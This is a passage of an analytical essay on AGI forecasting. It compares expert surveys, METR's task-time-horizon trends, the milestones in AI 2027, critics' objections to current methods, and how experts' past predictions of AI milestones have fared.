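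These dates assume that it happens this century, so the experts' overall forecast, which includes a 20% chance that it doesn't, is later. Their overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. They put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so if it rises evenly in between, their overall median is about 2057.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, expects AGI much sooner. In October 2026, *'It's Soon'* in The Free Press Journal reported that he expected it within two to three years and quoted him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer." He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. This definition is at least as demanding as the panel's in most respects, so a difference in definitions can't explain why his date is about twenty years earlier. Legg's 65% chance before 2028 is for minimal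 AGI, which is easier to reach.

### One disagreement, several decades

Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed AGI forecasting for the RAND Corporation in early 2026, say the central disagreement in the field is arguably whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. They match each view with a range of dates. People who think current designs need only more compute and small improvements expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. People who think it will take specific innovations, such as better ways to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. Those who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later.

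The most optimistic group believes the necessary ideas already exist, so its date in the bottleneck formula depends only on hardware and building time, which a forecaster can extrapolate. Everyone else thinks a new idea is still needed, and nobody can measure when it will arrive. A forecaster who isn't sure who is right has to combine the two cases.

In a made-up example, AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2027 to 2034 if today's methods are enough, and in any year from 2035 to 2074 if they aren't. The forecast then depends heavily on whether the forecaster thinks today's methods are enough.

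| Probability that today's methods are enough | Median date |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2031 |
| 60% | 2033 |
| 40% | 2041 |
| 20% | 2049 |

A modest change of mind, from 60% to 40%, moves the median by eight years even if the trends stay the same.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Forecasters with early dates tend to rely on measured trends, which require no theory of intelligence. The best-known measure comes from METR. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks, to find out how long each one takes. It then fits a curve to show how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. If *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

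$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When the task length *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time, so METR calls *h* the 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than people.

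*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to February 2026. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. The last row below comes from a press summary of that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
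|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old set, so the estimate depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

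A working year is about fifty working weeks, so going from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon takes 5.6 more doublings. Starting from November 2026, models would get there in the summer of 2028 if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, and in early 2030 if it goes back to doubling every seven months.

Even people who know the trend well have underestimated it recently. In early 2026, a METR forecaster who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave a median guess of 24 hours for the length of task a model could do by the end of the year, already above the long-run trend. In April, the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a stricter question about the length of task a model could do 80% of the time. Their median guess for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's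 Claude Mythos.

The longest estimates are the least certain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could show its limits. The November update added longer tasks.

### What the trends don't measure

Nobody knows how long a time horizon on METR's measure would amount to AGI. The AI Futures Project, which used the measure in its forecasts, says it is unclear whether any finite length would be enough even to replace a company's programmers. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark them. A task of a given length is closer to what a new contractor could do in that time than to what an experienced employee could do, because the employee knows the project and their colleagues.

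Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes the charts badly misleading. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply. The length of real-world tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam is persuasive that models handle shorter tasks than the charts imply, but four months is a short period for judging growth. Employees may also hand over messier work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

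The Epoch Capabilities Index raises the same problem. In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 a year. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, a 13-point gain that should have taken more than ten months at that rate. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

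### The ladder in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* handles this by forecasting a series of milestones, most of which it defines by what a company would choose to do. These milestones can be compared with Solomonoff's.

| Milestone | Definition | Nearest in Solomonoff's list |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding | A much stronger version of C |
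| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Between E and F |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | E, extended to every field |
| Superintelligence | Far beyond human ability | G |

The newer list has no equivalent of Milestone B, the general theory. These forecasters assume that companies can reach every milestone without it. They also expect the later steps to go much faster. Solomonoff allowed ten years between E and F for machines to get cheap enough to copy, but in *AI 2027* the whole sequence from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year, because AI improves its own software.

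The AI Futures Project's simplest model for dating the Automated Coder uses "uplift", the number of times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In the summer of 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an uplift of 20 would mark the milestone. The wait is then

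$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives the spring of 2028. If today's uplift is only 1.2, the wait is 33 months, and if it is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in April, the wait is 13. The disagreement over how much AI helps programmers now is therefore worth more than a year and a half. It is also hard to settle by asking them. Sarma and colleagues describe an early-2025 trial by METR in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, though the programmers believed they had worked 20% faster.

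*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows the authors' dates moving later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. The group's December 2025 model had central dates of May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026). In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They later raised this to about 75%.

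METR's November report on faster progress at Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to change their minds again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculated that AI was already speeding up research by the amount forecast in the scenario for five months later. They all now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

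In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that anyone who believed what the companies were already saying should have changed their forecast months earlier. His criticism is fair, but it shows how unstable these forecasts are. A small change in the estimated rate of acceleration can move the date by years, and nobody has a theory for deciding which estimate to trust.

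### What the critics say is missing

Yann LeCun thinks that systems which produce text one token at a time can't reach human-level intelligence. According to Sarma and colleagues, he says these systems lack a model of how the world works, a connection to the senses, and the ability to plan. He proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which would predict an abstract summary of what happens next and leave out whatever can't be predicted. A system that tried to predict every detail of a video would waste most of its effort on things like the movement of leaves. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and could take much longer.

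Rich Sutton objects that a language model learns what a person would say next, while an animal learns what will happen when it acts. This is why he considers continual learning so important.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that deep learning is unreliable on problems unlike its training data and that researchers need to combine it with explicit symbols and rules. In 2024, researchers at Apple found good evidence of this unreliability. Adding a single irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems cut some models' accuracy by as much as 65%.

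Many researchers share these doubts. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The result is weak evidence about dates, because researchers might find the missing ideas quickly. It is also unclear what counts as a new idea. In late 2024, companies began training models to reason by rewarding correct answers, which could count either as more scaling or as one of the new ideas that most respondents thought necessary.

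### Which gaps have closed

In 2022 LeCun made one claim specific enough to check. He said everyone knows that if you push a table, the object on it moves too, but that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 answered a question about this correctly the next year. LeCun was right that few people write such things down, but he underestimated how much a model could infer from everything else they write.

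| Claimed gap | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical common sense (LeCun) | Closed for situations described in words |
| Planning over many steps (LeCun) | Largely closed in software, where models finish week-long tasks; unclear for messier work |
| A model of the world learned through the senses (LeCun) | Open, and disputed |
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems (Marcus) | Closed in much of mathematics; uneven elsewhere |
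| Continual learning from experience (Sutton) | Open, with promising experiments |

Marcus could argue that the progress in mathematics partly supports his view. Several of the proofs of 2026 went through a proof checker, a program that applies exact logical rules, so a neural network and a symbolic system worked together much as he recommends. But the networks found the arguments, and proof checkers are decades old, so if this combination was what was missing, it didn't require a new theory.

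Results on puzzle tests are more ambiguous. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to resist memorisation, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on the harder second version. Sarma and colleagues think it is unclear whether such scores come from better abstract reasoning or better methods for this kind of puzzle.

Memory is the clearest remaining weakness. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten areas of human cognition. GPT-5 reached 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4, but long-term memory was among its most serious weaknesses. This supports Sutton, since a worker who forgot each day's lessons would struggle in most jobs, however well they reasoned.

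A shortage of text may also limit scaling. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that models will use up the stock of high-quality public writing sometime between 2026 and 2032. Companies can partly avoid this by having models attempt problems with checkable answers and training them on the successful attempts. This works well for programming and mathematics, but much less well for work where people disagree about what a good result is.

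The critics have been right about several weaknesses but too confident that current methods couldn't overcome them. These methods have overcome weaknesses fastest in areas where a computer can check the answer. A forecaster who expects them to overcome the others needs a reason to think that slower and vaguer feedback will be enough.

### How well experts predicted particular tasks

Researchers' past forecasts help us judge how much weight their current ones deserve. The 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones and human-level AI. Scott Alexander graded the forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), and at first they looked very accurate. The median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. The researchers had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did.

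The 2022 survey asked about the same milestones, and its forecasts were much less accurate. AI had reached nine of the milestones by the time Alexander checked, all sooner than the median forecast, and eight fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals. ChatGPT reached five of them three months after the survey, although the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. The researchers also gave future dates for some milestones that AI had already reached, such as champion-level poker.

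In Alexander's explanation, people answer with a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, whatever the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had repeated the same waiting times, and not at all if they had stable, well-founded dates. On his account, the 2016 group was partly lucky.

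The researchers were also poor at judging which tasks would be hard. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to master the tasks and the actual order. They expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds first, but in 2023 people still played it better than machines. This should also lower confidence in lists of what current methods can't do.

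Progress in mathematics surprised the experts most. In 2016 their median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. AI systems were doing so by 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked about an even harder achievement, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and a quarter said 30% or less. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, 60% implies a chance of about 6% a year. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, in November 2026, a year after the panel's paper came out.

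These forecasts are about particular tasks. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself, because it has not arrived and so no forecast of it has been resolved. Skill at short-term questions may not carry over. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as robust signals and specific dates as weak ones. They also take the general shift towards earlier dates seriously, since surveys, prediction markets and compute models all show it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site uses a definition of AGI that is easier to meet than those in most surveys. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of these forecasters were reacting to the same few AI models.

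### Could a machine find the missing theory?

If AI can prove famous theorems, it might also produce the theory of intelligence that people have failed to find. Some open questions about deep learning are precise enough for AI to work on directly, such as whether a given training method reliably reaches a good solution on a given class of data. If AI can settle such questions, a mature theory could take less than the decade that Simon and colleagues expect.

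Other parts of the theory are less suited to proof, because a proof needs an exact statement to start from. Much of the theory is missing because nobody knows what to state. For example, researchers suspect that neural networks tend to learn "simple" rules, but nobody knows how to state this exactly. The mathematicians who posed the Riemann hypothesis and the other famous problems had already given exact statements of them.

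LeCun and Sutton also call for better designs, which a proof wouldn't necessarily provide. Sarma and colleagues describe a pessimistic view that current systems lack the creativity to invent the designs that would replace them, so people would have to invent them. Optimists answer that machines can find designs by trial and error, as deep learning's developers did. Neither side has decisive evidence yet. If the optimists are right, a missing idea would delay AGI much less than it would have in 1985, because machines would help look for it.

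Hassabis has proposed testing this kind of creativity by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and checking whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Most of the ingredients were in print by 1911: special relativity, the geometry of curved spaces, and measurements of a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. The system would have to connect these and work out a new account of gravity without being given a theorem to prove.

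A success would be strong evidence that current methods can produce basic new ideas, provided that no later physics had leaked into the training text or the questions. A failure would be harder to interpret. The system might fail for lack of data, because far less writing survives from before 1911 than today's models are trained on. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, so passing the test is much harder than matching an ordinary person.
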